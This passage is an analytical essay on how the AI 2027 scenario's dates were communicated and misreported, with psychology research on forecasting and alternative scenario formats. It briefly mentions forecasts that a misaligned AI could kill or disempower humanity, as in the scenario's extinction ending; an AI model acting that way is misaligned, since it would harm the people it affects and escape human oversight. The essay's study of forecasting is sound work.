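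The foreword was also ambiguous about what the year meant. The phrase "best guess" and the stated goal of "predictive accuracy" suggest that the authors expected the events to happen when the story puts them. Further down, however, they compared their task to predicting "how World War 3 in 2027 would go", which someone could do without believing that a war will probably start that year. On that reading, the year is an assumption, and the authors are predicting what would follow from it. They didn't tell readers which reading to use, and most people who see a year in a title will take it as the date the authors expect.

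In his April 2025 essay for MIRI, Harms predicted that people would look back on the scenario and think it was too fast, because something unlikely that the story left out would have happened. He attributed this to people not being "prediction-literate" and knew of no way around it. But he thought it best to predict the backlash in writing beforehand, and he wished the authors had done so more visibly than in footnote 1 and a few other places.

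Lifland replied that the team plausibly should have signalled this more strongly, though he thought a first footnote was already fairly prominent. A writer can say "my median is later than this" without losing credibility among the rationalists, the online community around LessWrong to which much of the scenario's early audience belonged. Lifland worried that a more prominent caveat might have badly damaged the authors' credibility with many readers outside that community.

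He may well have been right about those readers, but the defence is awkward because, if they would have trusted the story less on learning that its authors expected later dates, part of their trust depended on not knowing. Lifland was more willing to admit a mistake about the within-model chart that the team circulated with its forecasts. The chart showed earlier dates than the forecasters believed, but the team used it because it was close to their overall views and they had no time to draw another.

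By around August 2025 the team had moved the footnote up to the title. A critic who had written a long rebuttal of the scenario believed the authors' research gave 2027 as the median for every milestone from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, and complained that the website had no banner to correct this. Kokotajlo replied that the rebuttal's main point seemed to be that AI would take longer than 2027, and that "we actually all agree on that". He pointed to the footnote and said he supposed the team could have put it in the main text. The critic found it "very small and easy to miss", but did not think the authors had misrepresented anything.

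Once they had cleared this up, the two still disagreed about when a superhuman coder would arrive. Kokotajlo thought it would probably be within five years, and said the rest of the team thought it would probably be within ten. The critic was sure it would take until at least 2037 and, when pressed for a median, offered 2050 with very little confidence. That is a large disagreement about how AI works, but the rebuttal had focused on a year that neither of them believed in.

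### The "postponed" scenario of November 2025

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He said the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published and were now "a bit longer still". He gave his current estimate as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". His previous median, from August, had been the end of 2029. AI Futures Project counts "2030" as the middle of that year, so it records a change of about six months.

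Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of claims that AGI is near, treated it as a retraction. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote that the scenario was off and that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. He added that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". Marcus also wrote that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was furious at having been "sold a bill of goods".

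Marcus was only barely right about the decade. Kokotajlo's median fell in the middle of 2030, so he gave slightly less than a 50% chance to the years before 2030. The claim about Trump's term doesn't follow from the forecast. Kokotajlo's later forecast, which Toby Ord quoted in 2026, still implied a 28% chance of transformative AI before the term ended. Marcus had his own reasons for thinking the chance was far lower, but he couldn't cite Kokotajlo in support of them.

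He also described AI 2027 as the scenario in which AI reaches AGI in 2027 and "in short order kills us all". In the story, the extinction happens in 2030, and in only one of the two endings. A reader who heard that doomsday had been "postponed" from 2027 to "around 2030" would therefore have mistaken two AGI dates for extinction dates, since 2027 was the story's date for AGI and 2030 was Kokotajlo's.

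Marcus had made a better objection when the scenario came out. He granted that the future could conceivably go exactly as described, but thought it vastly more likely that it would not. The authors would have agreed, since every detailed story is improbable. The objection would have been just as strong if Kokotajlo's median had never moved.

Marcus's larger complaint was that American policy, and much of the economy, now rested on the expectation of imminent AGI. He suspected that the White House was guided by podcasts that had promoted AI 2027 and refused to let him answer it. He offered little evidence that any particular policy depended on the year 2027, but he did identify a way for caveats to get lost, since people who hear about a scenario on a podcast don't see its footnotes. Krishnan's anger, if Marcus described it correctly, suggests that at least one senior official thought the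 authors were going back on a promise.

On 22 November Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they "don't know exactly when AGI will be built", that 2027 was their "modal (most likely) year at the time of publication", and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The phrase "somewhat longer" links to a tutorial on right-skewed histograms rather than to the median dates.

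### The press coverage of January 2026

The group published its new forecasting model at the end of December 2025. Newspapers covered it in January, and most of them wrote about a delay.

The Independent reported in *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* that the original project was "built around the prediction" that 2027 was the most likely year for AI to automate coding, with superintelligence following later that year. The new model moved automated coding to the 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. The article also put the delay at "about" three years, although 2034 is seven years after 2027. It did not explain that these figures measure different things. The three-year figure probably comes from the group's comparison of its new model with its old one, whereas the seven-year figure compares the new model with the story.

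In *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, an article for the business magazine Inc, Sheridan (2026) wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027, and that he now forecast superintelligence for 2034 without knowing "if and when" AI would destroy humanity. The April 2027 date is wrong. In the story, April 2027 is a month after coding is automated, eight months before superintelligence and about three years before anybody dies. The authors had also not been sure of the extinction. Lifland told AXRP that he gave less than a 50% chance to a misaligned AI killing all humans, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

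The Guardian's headline had a leading expert delaying the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity", and the Daily Mirror's promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". The Washington Post covered the change as well. Later that month AI Futures Project published a correction, in which it wrote that the coverage contained "substantial errors" and sorted them by outlet:

| Error, according to AI Futures Project | Guardian | Independent | Inc | Daily Mirror | Washington Post |
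|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied that the authors had been confident about 2027 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Compared the old modal year with the new model's median-parameter run | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Compared the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new medians | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Presented Lifland's model settings as Kokotajlo's view | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |

The first error is reading 2027 as a confident prediction. None of the authors would have been surprised to see 2028 begin without AGI. A headline about an expert who "predicted" the end of humanity in 2027 omits this uncertainty. It also makes any later date look like an admission of error, when the authors had thought a later date more likely from the start.

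Comparisons between a modal year and a median are harder to spot, because both figures are real. Suppose a forecaster's modal year is 2027 and their median is 2028. If a newspaper prints the mode in April and the median the following January, its readers will see a one-year delay even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. The date from the model's median-parameter run can also differ from anyone's median.

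The last error in the table came from the model's website, which showed dates based on Lifland's settings unless the visitor chose others. Lifland said on AXRP that the group used his settings because he was the model's first author. The page named him next to the graphs, but journalists attributed the dates to Kokotajlo, who is better known. Lifland's dates were several years later than Kokotajlo's, so the mistake made Kokotajlo's change of mind look much bigger than it was.

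The group's list is slightly inconsistent. Sheridan plainly attributed the 2034 date to Kokotajlo, but Inc isn't on the list for that error. The Independent is on it, although its article, as it now reads, attributes 2034 to the group's model and quotes Kokotajlo's "around 2030" separately. Its fault was letting readers assume that the model's date was also the opinion of Kokotajlo, who leads the project.

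Mixing up milestones may have misled the public most, but the group has no separate entry for it. Inc's article compared the end of the world in 2027 with superintelligence in 2034. Readers of such a comparison will think an expert has postponed the apocalypse by seven years, when the two dates are for different events. The Independent did better on this point, comparing coding dates with coding dates and superintelligence dates with superintelligence dates.

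### How far Kokotajlo's forecast had moved

Between the release of AI 2027 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of the year. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, or about three and a half years. Both changes are much smaller than the seven years between 2027 and 2034.

Replacing 2027 with Kokotajlo's old median as the start date removes one year from the apparent seven-year delay. Correcting the end date removes another three and a half, because the 2034 figure was for superintelligence instead of AGI and came from a computer model that used another person's settings and left out the adjustments a forecaster would make. The authors had tried to prevent confusion between mode and median with the footnote and the foreword note, but that confusion accounts for only the first year. Most of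 the exaggeration came from confusion over the new date, which neither notice addressed.

In the correction, AI Futures Project called the comparison of an old mode with a new median "wrong, but tricky", and accepted some of the blame because it had not given much prominence to its old medians or its new mode. It had also noticed that people other than journalists were having trouble following how its views had changed.

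The Independent's article shows how a reporter who had read the caveats could still make the mistake. It called 2027 the "most likely year", as the foreword note did, and quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication. But the reporter needed a specific earlier date to describe the change, and 2027 was the only one available. If the note had given Kokotajlo's old median as 2028, the reporter could have used that.

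The correction didn't reach everyone who repeated the story. Nine months later, in October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, on a small AI news site, that Kokotajlo had revised his "median AGI timeline" from 2027 to 2034 that January. Kokotajlo's median had not been 2027 since the beginning of 2025, and his new one was December 2030. The article was also out of date when it appeared, because AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts to earlier dates in April, in a post subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and again in August. Four weeks after Voss's article, the forecasts were back at 2027.

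### What each notice told readers

| Notice | Where readers find it | Milestone | Dates or statistics | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote, April 2025 | On the introduction's second sentence | AGI | Medians later than the story | None |
| Same footnote, by about August 2025 | On the title | AGI | Medians later than the story | None |
| Note of 22 November 2025 | In the foreword | AGI | Modal year 2027, medians "somewhat longer" | None |
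| Correction, January 2026 | On the group's blog | Several, with definitions | Modal years, medians and median-parameter runs | A graph of Kokotajlo's full forecast for TED-AI |
| New default settings, January 2026 | On the model's website | Several | Kokotajlo's settings in place of Lifland's | No new one |

Moving the footnote to the title put it where every visitor would look, but a small raised number is easy to ignore, and people who saw the title only in a headline or podcast listing would not see the footnote. The foreword note was the first notice in the main text. It comes several paragraphs down, after an offer of prizes for alternative scenarios, and readers who skip straight to "Mid 2025" will miss it. By September 2026 the title no longer had a footnote, so only the foreword note remained of the two.

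The note gives a milestone and two statistics, which is more than most newspaper articles did, but its phrase "modal (most likely) year" is a weakness. Readers who don't know the word "modal" will rely on the translation in brackets, and they can easily take "most likely" to mean "more likely than not". The sentence then mentions longer medians, which corrects the mistake only for readers who know what a median is. The authors could have avoided both terms by giving probabilities. Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the co-authors who published a figure gave about 20%. Readers who know no statistics would understand from those numbers that all of them thought AGI would probably not arrive by then.

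The January correction is much more complete. Its table separates the three kinds of date for each forecaster, and its history of the two men's medians goes back to 2018, with most entries either sourced or marked as guesses. A careful journalist could have used it to write an accurate article, but it appeared after the articles it corrects. It is also a long blog post with a table that readers have to scroll sideways to see in full, so it was useful mainly to people who already suspected that something was wrong.

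Changing the default settings was probably the most effective of these measures, though it added no explanation. The old page was clearly labeled with Lifland's name, and several newspapers got the name wrong anyway. Under the new default, a reporter who ignores the label and assumes the dates are Kokotajlo's will be right. The disadvantage is that Kokotajlo's forecast has usually been the earliest in the group, so a visitor who takes the page for the group's shared opinion will now get a date that is too early, whereas the old default gave one later than Kokotajlo's.

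Notices also go out of date. The foreword note ends with a link to "our latest forecasts", which in September 2026 still led to a Kokotajlo forecast labelled 26 January 2026. The group had published two updates since then, both toward earlier dates. A reader who followed the link to check whether 2027 was too early would have found a median of late 2029 for the Automated Coder, almost two years later than Kokotajlo's median by then.

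### Lifland's verdict, and a complaint from the other side

In the AXRP interview, published in August 2026, Filan asked whether people had got the right impression from the scenario. Lifland said that many readers had focused on the date, more than the team expected, in part because of the scenario's name. He thought this was partly good, because many people had come to believe that AGI could arrive soon, "and that is kind of what we were trying to say". But some had fixed on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed that it wasn't the authors' median.

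The scenario got more attention than Lifland had expected, at about the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible, and most of the reaction was positive. But he was disappointed that so much attention led to so little good work. The authors had offered prizes for alternative scenarios, and the entries were less exciting than they had hoped. The title may be part of the reason. A reader who takes AI 2027 as a claim about a date can simply respond that the date is wrong, as the critic with the eggnog did, without writing a different story. The title can't be the whole explanation, though, because Lifland also credited critics with finding real faults in the timelines model by looking hard at the dates.

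By November 2026 a reader was complaining that the group hedged too much. The day after its forecasts returned to 2027, Wennerberg (2026) wrote in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the threat of extinction was "buried within paragraphs of dry qualifiers", both in the update and in a long post about it by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Protesters from the group Stop AI, whose posters read "AI will kill us all", at least stated the threat clearly.

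Shlegeris had in fact put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year AI misalignment would make normal life impossible for his readers, most likely because they were dead or enslaved or caught up in the resulting wars. That is more alarming and more precise than the poster, which has no date. Wennerberg quoted the sentence in full, so at least one reader noticed the claim despite its qualifiers. But the complaint supports Lifland's worry from April 2025 that readers outside the rationalist community would take careful wording as a sign that the writer didn't really mean it.

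Wennerberg read the new forecast more carefully than most of the press had read the old one, and kept the condition that AI development stays on its current path. But the post describes a Superhuman AI Researcher as an AI that can match an employee of an AI company, which requires much less than the group's definition.

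## Experiments on how people judge a single story about the future

Many of the people who thought an expert had promised AGI in 2027 had read a misleading headline. But psychologists have also found that a detailed account of an event can make it seem more likely, even to professional forecasters. Most of their experiments used a sentence or two about politics, floods or the weather, so applying the results to a story as long as AI 2027 takes some guesswork.

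### Detail and the conjunction fallacy

Adding a detail to a prediction can't make it more probable. "AI automates coding in 2027 and China steals the model" can come true only if "AI automates coding in 2027" does too. This is the conjunction rule, and people who rate the longer claim as more probable commit the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 Canadian undergraduates as an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

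The psychologists ran a version closer to scenario writing in July 1982, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of the same break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The forecasters also answered a question about oil, and 245 students answered one about a flood:

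| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Diplomatic break: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and a diplomatic break: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in American oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the same fall: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood drowning over 1,000 people in North America: 2.2% | Californian earthquake causing a flood that drowns over 1,000: 3.1% |

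(The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded one group of a route to a diplomatic break that the other group hadn't considered, and anyone who notices a plausible new route should raise their estimate. If so, the forecasters who saw only the break went wrong by not thinking hard enough about how it could happen. Similarly, a reader of AI 2027 who had given AGI by 2027 almost no chance because they couldn't imagine how it would come about might sensibly give it more after reading a coherent account.

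This can't explain the Linda result, since those students saw both statements. It also can't explain why physicians made the same error despite their medical expertise. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms by probability. When the list included both an unlikely symptom and the same symptom paired with a typical one, the physicians ranked the pair as more probable 91% of the time on average.

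A reader of a long scenario has even less protection, because they never see the short version of the claim next to the long one. The essay *Burdensome Details* makes this point about futurists. People who learn to correct themselves in a side-by-side comparison may still accept "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories" when they have nothing to compare them with.

Including Poland more than tripled the forecasters' estimate for the diplomatic break, but the estimate in the table is still less than one chance in 200. They were far from expecting the break to happen. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a story can inflate a probability, but not the claim that people come to treat the story as what will happen.

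### A higher probability or a certain date

Suppose a reader gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, then reads AI 2027 and raises that to 10%. The authors who published a figure put the chance between about 20% and 40%. If their forecasts were reasonable, reading the story made this reader's estimate more accurate. A second reader who goes from 2% to 95% is more than twice as confident as the most confident of those authors, and has mistaken one possible path for a forecast.

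Both readers would tell an interviewer that the story made AGI in 2027 seem more likely. An experimenter could tell them apart only by asking for probabilities at several dates, before and after reading, and checking whether the answers bunch around one year, which none of the classic experiments did.

Some evidence suggests that readers would handle such questions well. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students to rank predictions about a runner whose best time for the mile was 4 minutes 6 seconds. No student thought he was more likely to run it in under 4 minutes than in under 4:06. But in the same list, 76% made a conjunction error by ranking the combination of a fast second half and a mile under 4 minutes as more likely than one of the two alone. People seem to follow the conjunction rule when the claims lie along a single scale and to break it when a causal link connects them. "By 2027"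 and "by 2030" lie along a single scale, so few readers should think the earlier date more probable. They are more likely to misjudge the probability of the theft of the model or the race with China.

People also treat what is typical differently from what is common. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's studies, 68% of 105 students said it was more "representative" for a woman at their university to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds than to weigh more than 135. When another 102 students were asked which group had more women, 78% correctly chose the heavier one. Similarly, the modal year for AGI can seem the typical outcome even when AGI is much more likely to arrive later. The second group's answers suggest that a reader told that 2027 is the "most likely year" may form a less accurate picture than one asked how often AGI would arrive after 2027.

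Tversky and Kahneman warned against using scenarios to judge probability. One reason they gave was that this method favours an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. A delay to AGI is an outcome of the second kind. A war, a funding collapse, a new law or a persistent technical problem could each cause one, but none of them makes as good a story as the plan working. Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible.

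### Imagining an event

Just picturing an event may also make a reader think it more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on this. In the first, held before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

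Some of the students also had to explain how the imagined event came about, and this made no difference. Carroll attributed the effect to availability, the tendency to judge an event as likely when it comes to mind easily. If the same is true of AI scenarios, picturing the events in AI 2027 may persuade readers more than its careful causal reasoning does.

In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter extended the finding to people's own lives. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Imagining the event also affected how readily they later complied with a request.

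AI 2027 has readers imagine far more than a football season, and for much longer, so its effect could be larger. It could also be smaller, because Carroll's students were predicting familiar events they had no strong reason to doubt, while many people find superintelligence absurd. The two endings should help somewhat, since readers picture both humanity's extinction and its survival. But both endings follow a takeoff in 2027, and the story gives readers no practice in imagining 2035 without AGI. A single account can change when readers expect somebody else to finish a task. In the tax-return experiment described earlier, readers of an optimistic story expected the writer to file much sooner than readers of a pessimistic one did.

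### When forecasters show the uncertainty

Showing readers the whole range of possible dates may not solve this problem. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, describe how often people mistake a picture of uncertainty for one of a definite quantity, which they call the deterministic construal error.

Joslyn and Savelli came across a misreading of uncertainty ranges while testing temperature forecasts. Participants saw a best forecast with a bracket around it, which marked the range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature. Although a prominent key explained each number, 36% of participants took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. Joslyn and Savelli tried dashed lines, blurred edges and a key inside the forecast, and then replaced the bracket with a plus-or-minus figure, but people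 kept making the mistake. When they dropped the picture and gave the same information in words and numbers, 94% of participants identified the forecast temperatures correctly.

A better-known example is the hurricane cone, which American forecasters draw on maps to show where the centre of a storm may go. The cone widens with time because the path becomes harder to predict. Joslyn and Savelli review several studies in which people, including some emergency managers, took the cone for the size of the storm and thought the hurricane would grow. Drawing a set of possible paths instead reduced this mistake, but led people to expect more damage to a place just because one of the lines crossed it.

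Readers can make similar mistakes with a range of AI dates. Kokotajlo's August 2026 range for the Automated Coder runs from January 2027 to April 2030, which a reader could easily take to mean that automation will start in the first month and finish in the last. If several dated scenarios are like several lines on the map, readers may worry more about the years in which a story happens to end than about the years between.

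Plain text doesn't prevent every misreading. Most respondents in a German survey thought that a 30% chance of rain meant rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the day. Vague words are less clear than numbers. In research that Joslyn and Savelli cite, people took "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%, and they tended to take "possible" to mean either about 5% or about 55%.

In Joslyn and Savelli's own experiments, people who received numerical probabilities trusted the forecast more and made better decisions than people who received a single value. The probabilities also reduced the harm done by errors and false alarms. These benefits were as large for people with no more than a high school education as for college graduates. The results count against Lifland's worry that a more prominent caveat would have damaged the authors' credibility outside the rationalist community. They also suggest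 that a stated probability might have reduced the mockery when the authors' forecasts changed.

However, weather forecasts are a favourable case, because people have had practice with them that nobody has had with forecasts of AGI. People get a weather forecast every day and soon find out whether it was right, so they have learned not to take it literally. Participants who saw only a single temperature expected a wider range of outcomes than those who were given the 80% range.

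### Adding a number or an opposing argument

Conjunction errors become much less common when people think in terms of counts. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Small changes to the question made a large difference:

| How the question was put | Students who gave the combination a higher figure |
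|---|---|
| In percentages | 65% |
| In percentages, after also estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| As a number out of 100 men | 25% |
| As a number out of 100 men, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

A scenario's authors could borrow the health survey's wording and tell readers that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 in about 40 of 100 possible futures. This may not work as well, because readers can picture 100 men in a survey more easily than 100 futures. The fallacy was also harder to reduce in the Linda problem, where Tversky and Kahneman tried other remedies. When students could bet $10 on one of the two statements about Linda, 56% still chose the longer one. AI 2027 may be closer to the Linda problem, since it has more characters than the health survey.

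AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, read one short argument, and estimated again. The first poll listed counterarguments beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate while 7 raised it. In the main poll, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3%.

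The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising participants' estimates. It gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, while the average participant had started at 24%. A commenter suggested that people had moved toward the number they were shown. If so, a probability printed next to a story would pull readers' estimates up or down depending on where they began, which is roughly what an author should want. But this is a guess about what AI Impacts calls a "small and scrappy poll". Participants also found a dummy argument, about AI's contribution to music production, more compelling than most of the real ones.

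None of these experiments added a probability or a rival account to a long story and tested whether readers' forecasts became more accurate. Accuracy would be hard to measure until the dates have passed, but an experimenter could measure whether readers know what the authors believe. The notices on AI 2027 were meant to keep readers from misunderstanding those beliefs.

### Readers of AI forecasts

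There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to read a long AI scenario and then asked them for dates or probabilities. The closest is a survey experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read a short passage about experts who expected "transformative AI" to take people's jobs, with a different date for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group read no forecast.

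Reading any of the forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment, but an earlier date generally did not make them more concerned than a later one. Nor did it increase support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Participants also estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated. According to a university press release, UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the forecasts did not meaningfully change those estimates. The release also reports that only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found it more believable. (Elsewhere the release has shorter timelines making people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with this.)

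This is some evidence against both the argument that an early date makes a better warning and the fear that readers accept whatever year they are given. But Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away and AI was much weaker. Their participants also read only a brief passage that asserted a date, whereas most of AI 2027 is meant to make its date believable.

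Other experiments have measured how people feel about a risk instead of when they expect it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own life after a policy failure, with an AI system suggesting details. One experiment, with 1,007 participants, was about cuts to science funding, and the other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In both, the risk felt a little under 0.4 standard deviations closer to people who wrote a personal story than to people who read a fixed one by an expert. Support for the related policy rose by 0.54 standard deviations in the satellite experiment but by only 0.16 in the science funding experiment. So a risk can feel closer without a comparable change in support for the policy, and neither measures how probable people think the risk is. AI 2027 is a fixed story about executives and officials,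 so it may make the risk feel less close than a story about the reader would.

The largest reported change in probability comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and they became more confident in their answers. Those who knew less about the subject beforehand changed more. Because there was no comparison group, we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice in a room full of interested people. Asking about confidence was still useful, since a reader who has become too sure of one year should report higher confidence.

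Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned each of 111 AI researchers and engineers to read one of four passages. One passage came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AI progress in the near future. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, including "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after reading. The study averaged fewer than thirty people per passage, so it could detect only large effects, and agreement ratings can't be converted into dates. A trial called *Anticipating AI*, about beliefs in technological progress and decisions to learn new skills, was due to finish in September 2026, but its investigators have kept the design secret so that participants don't learn it.

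Menon and Zhang's method would need only modest changes to test a scenario directly. Researchers could give some people AI 2027 as published, others the same story moved to 2030, and others a version with the authors' probabilities at the top of the first page. Participants would then estimate the probability of AGI by 2027, 2030 and 2040, and say what they thought the authors' estimates were.

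## Other ways to present an uncertain date

Besides attaching a notice to a story about one year, authors can set the story at their median date, write several stories, count time from a milestone, leave the year out of the title, or print their whole forecast beside the text. Each option would have prevented some of the mistakes people made about AI 2027. But most also make a story harder to write or follow, and some would probably have reduced the scenario's readership.

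### A story set at the median

Authors who set a story at their own median can't be accused of choosing an earlier date than they believe in. The AI Futures Project came close to doing this in its next large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026. The 2040 in the title results from a slowdown that the authors recommend. Without it, the story would reach superintelligence in about 2030. According to *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide by a Japanese consultant (Hamamoto, 2026), 2030 was lead author Thomas Larsen's median when the work began, as 2027 had once been Kokotajlo's.

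The story started from its lead author's median, which not everybody shared. In August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that 2030 was "a bit of a long timeline scenario" from his perspective. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview from the week before, put his median for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028. The group's forecasts then moved further from the story. In the story, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in mid-2030 if nobody slows down, but four months after publication all the group's forecasters expected one in 2027.

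A median story also leaves readers with a single year. Toby Ord wrote in his essay on broad timelines that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that the event hasn't happened. His example is Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for TED-AI, which had a median of 2030. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to arrival within about a year and another 10% to arrival more than 25 years away, but someone who hears "four years" will understand something like three to five.

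Later dates also require more invention. Nine years before Ord wrote about this problem, there were no large language models. He noted that by 2035 there would be a president elected in 2032, and there could be new leading companies after a crash, a strong Chinese chip industry that American export controls had helped create, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and double-digit unemployment. A writer has to choose among these possibilities. AI 2027 mostly avoided such choices by reaching superintelligence in under three years.

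### Several stories at different dates

Kokotajlo's solution is to write more than one scenario. He told Lawfare that because the group is uncertain about timelines, it wants its scenarios to have "different years in which it happens by default". The first used 2027 and the second 2030. He has also shared *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), in which Romeo Dean, who co-wrote both scenarios, described the path he most expected. A reader who knows all three is unlikely to think the group is sure of one year.

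The main drawback of writing several scenarios is the time it takes. In its launch post for *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project wrote that it had spent most of the past year on the scenario. Dean wrote his over three Sundays and warned readers that it was rough. A set of quick stories is possible, but quick stories don't get a million visitors, and most people will only hear of the most famous scenario.

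Stories published one at a time can also look like revisions of a forecast. Hamamoto describes the default date as having moved from 2027 to 2030. The date in the stories did move, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when AI 2027 came out and about 2028 again when AI 2040 did. People who see only the titles may conclude that the group now expects superintelligence thirteen years later than it did before.

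Authors could avoid this by publishing the stories together and stating how fast each one is. No one seems to have published a set of AI stories at stated percentiles. Under the invented forecast in the first table, a fast story at the 20th percentile would reach the milestone in mid-2027, a middle one in mid-2029, and a slow one at the 80th percentile some time after 2032. Percentiles can be counted from either end, and even Alexander counted his from the slow end, so plain words would be safer. The fast story could begin, "There is a one-in-five chance that AI will arrive at least this early."

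Readers could misread even that statement, because the one-in-five chance applies only to the date of the milestone, not to the whole story. Very slow stories have a different problem. If the forecaster gives a 10% chance that the milestone never arrives, a story at the 95th percentile never reaches it, and the author has to hold readers' attention with an AI that keeps falling short.

### Different futures instead of different dates

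*The future of AI* (2025), by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, varies the course of events more than the arrival date. It has five scenarios with two endings each. In "Plateau", AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrow uses. In "Big AI", a few companies come to dominate. The other three are "Diplomacy", "Arms Race" and "Take-off". The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one developer or many are in the lead.

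CFG started with 25 factors and kept nine, including whether AI can make AI research three times faster and whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. It treated each factor as true or false, which gave 512 combinations. The team then discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the outside experts who commented on drafts.

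The stories still have dates, but the paired endings make it hard to read those dates as firm predictions. In "Plateau", a fictional company called FrontierAI gambles in early 2027 on a training run that uses five times as much computing power as any public model's did. In one ending the run disappoints, AI shares collapse, and people gradually find good uses for the tools they already have. In the other the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and by early 2028 criminals are using altered copies for mass hacking. Each scenario also begins with a list of its assumptions, so readers who reject the story can see which assumption they disagree with.

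CFG considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but chose not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility rather than focus on which was most likely. The number of scenarios with a given outcome doesn't indicate how likely that outcome is either. CFG left out the possibility that powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy.

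Picking the middle scenario is no safer. CFG estimated how each scenario's best AI would score at the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. For "Take-off", its fastest scenario, it used about 1.21, which was also the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus. On this measure at least, the forecasters' median was at the fastest end of CFG's set. A government dividing a budget between preparing for "Plateau" and "Take-off" needs this kind of information, which the scenarios alone don't provide.

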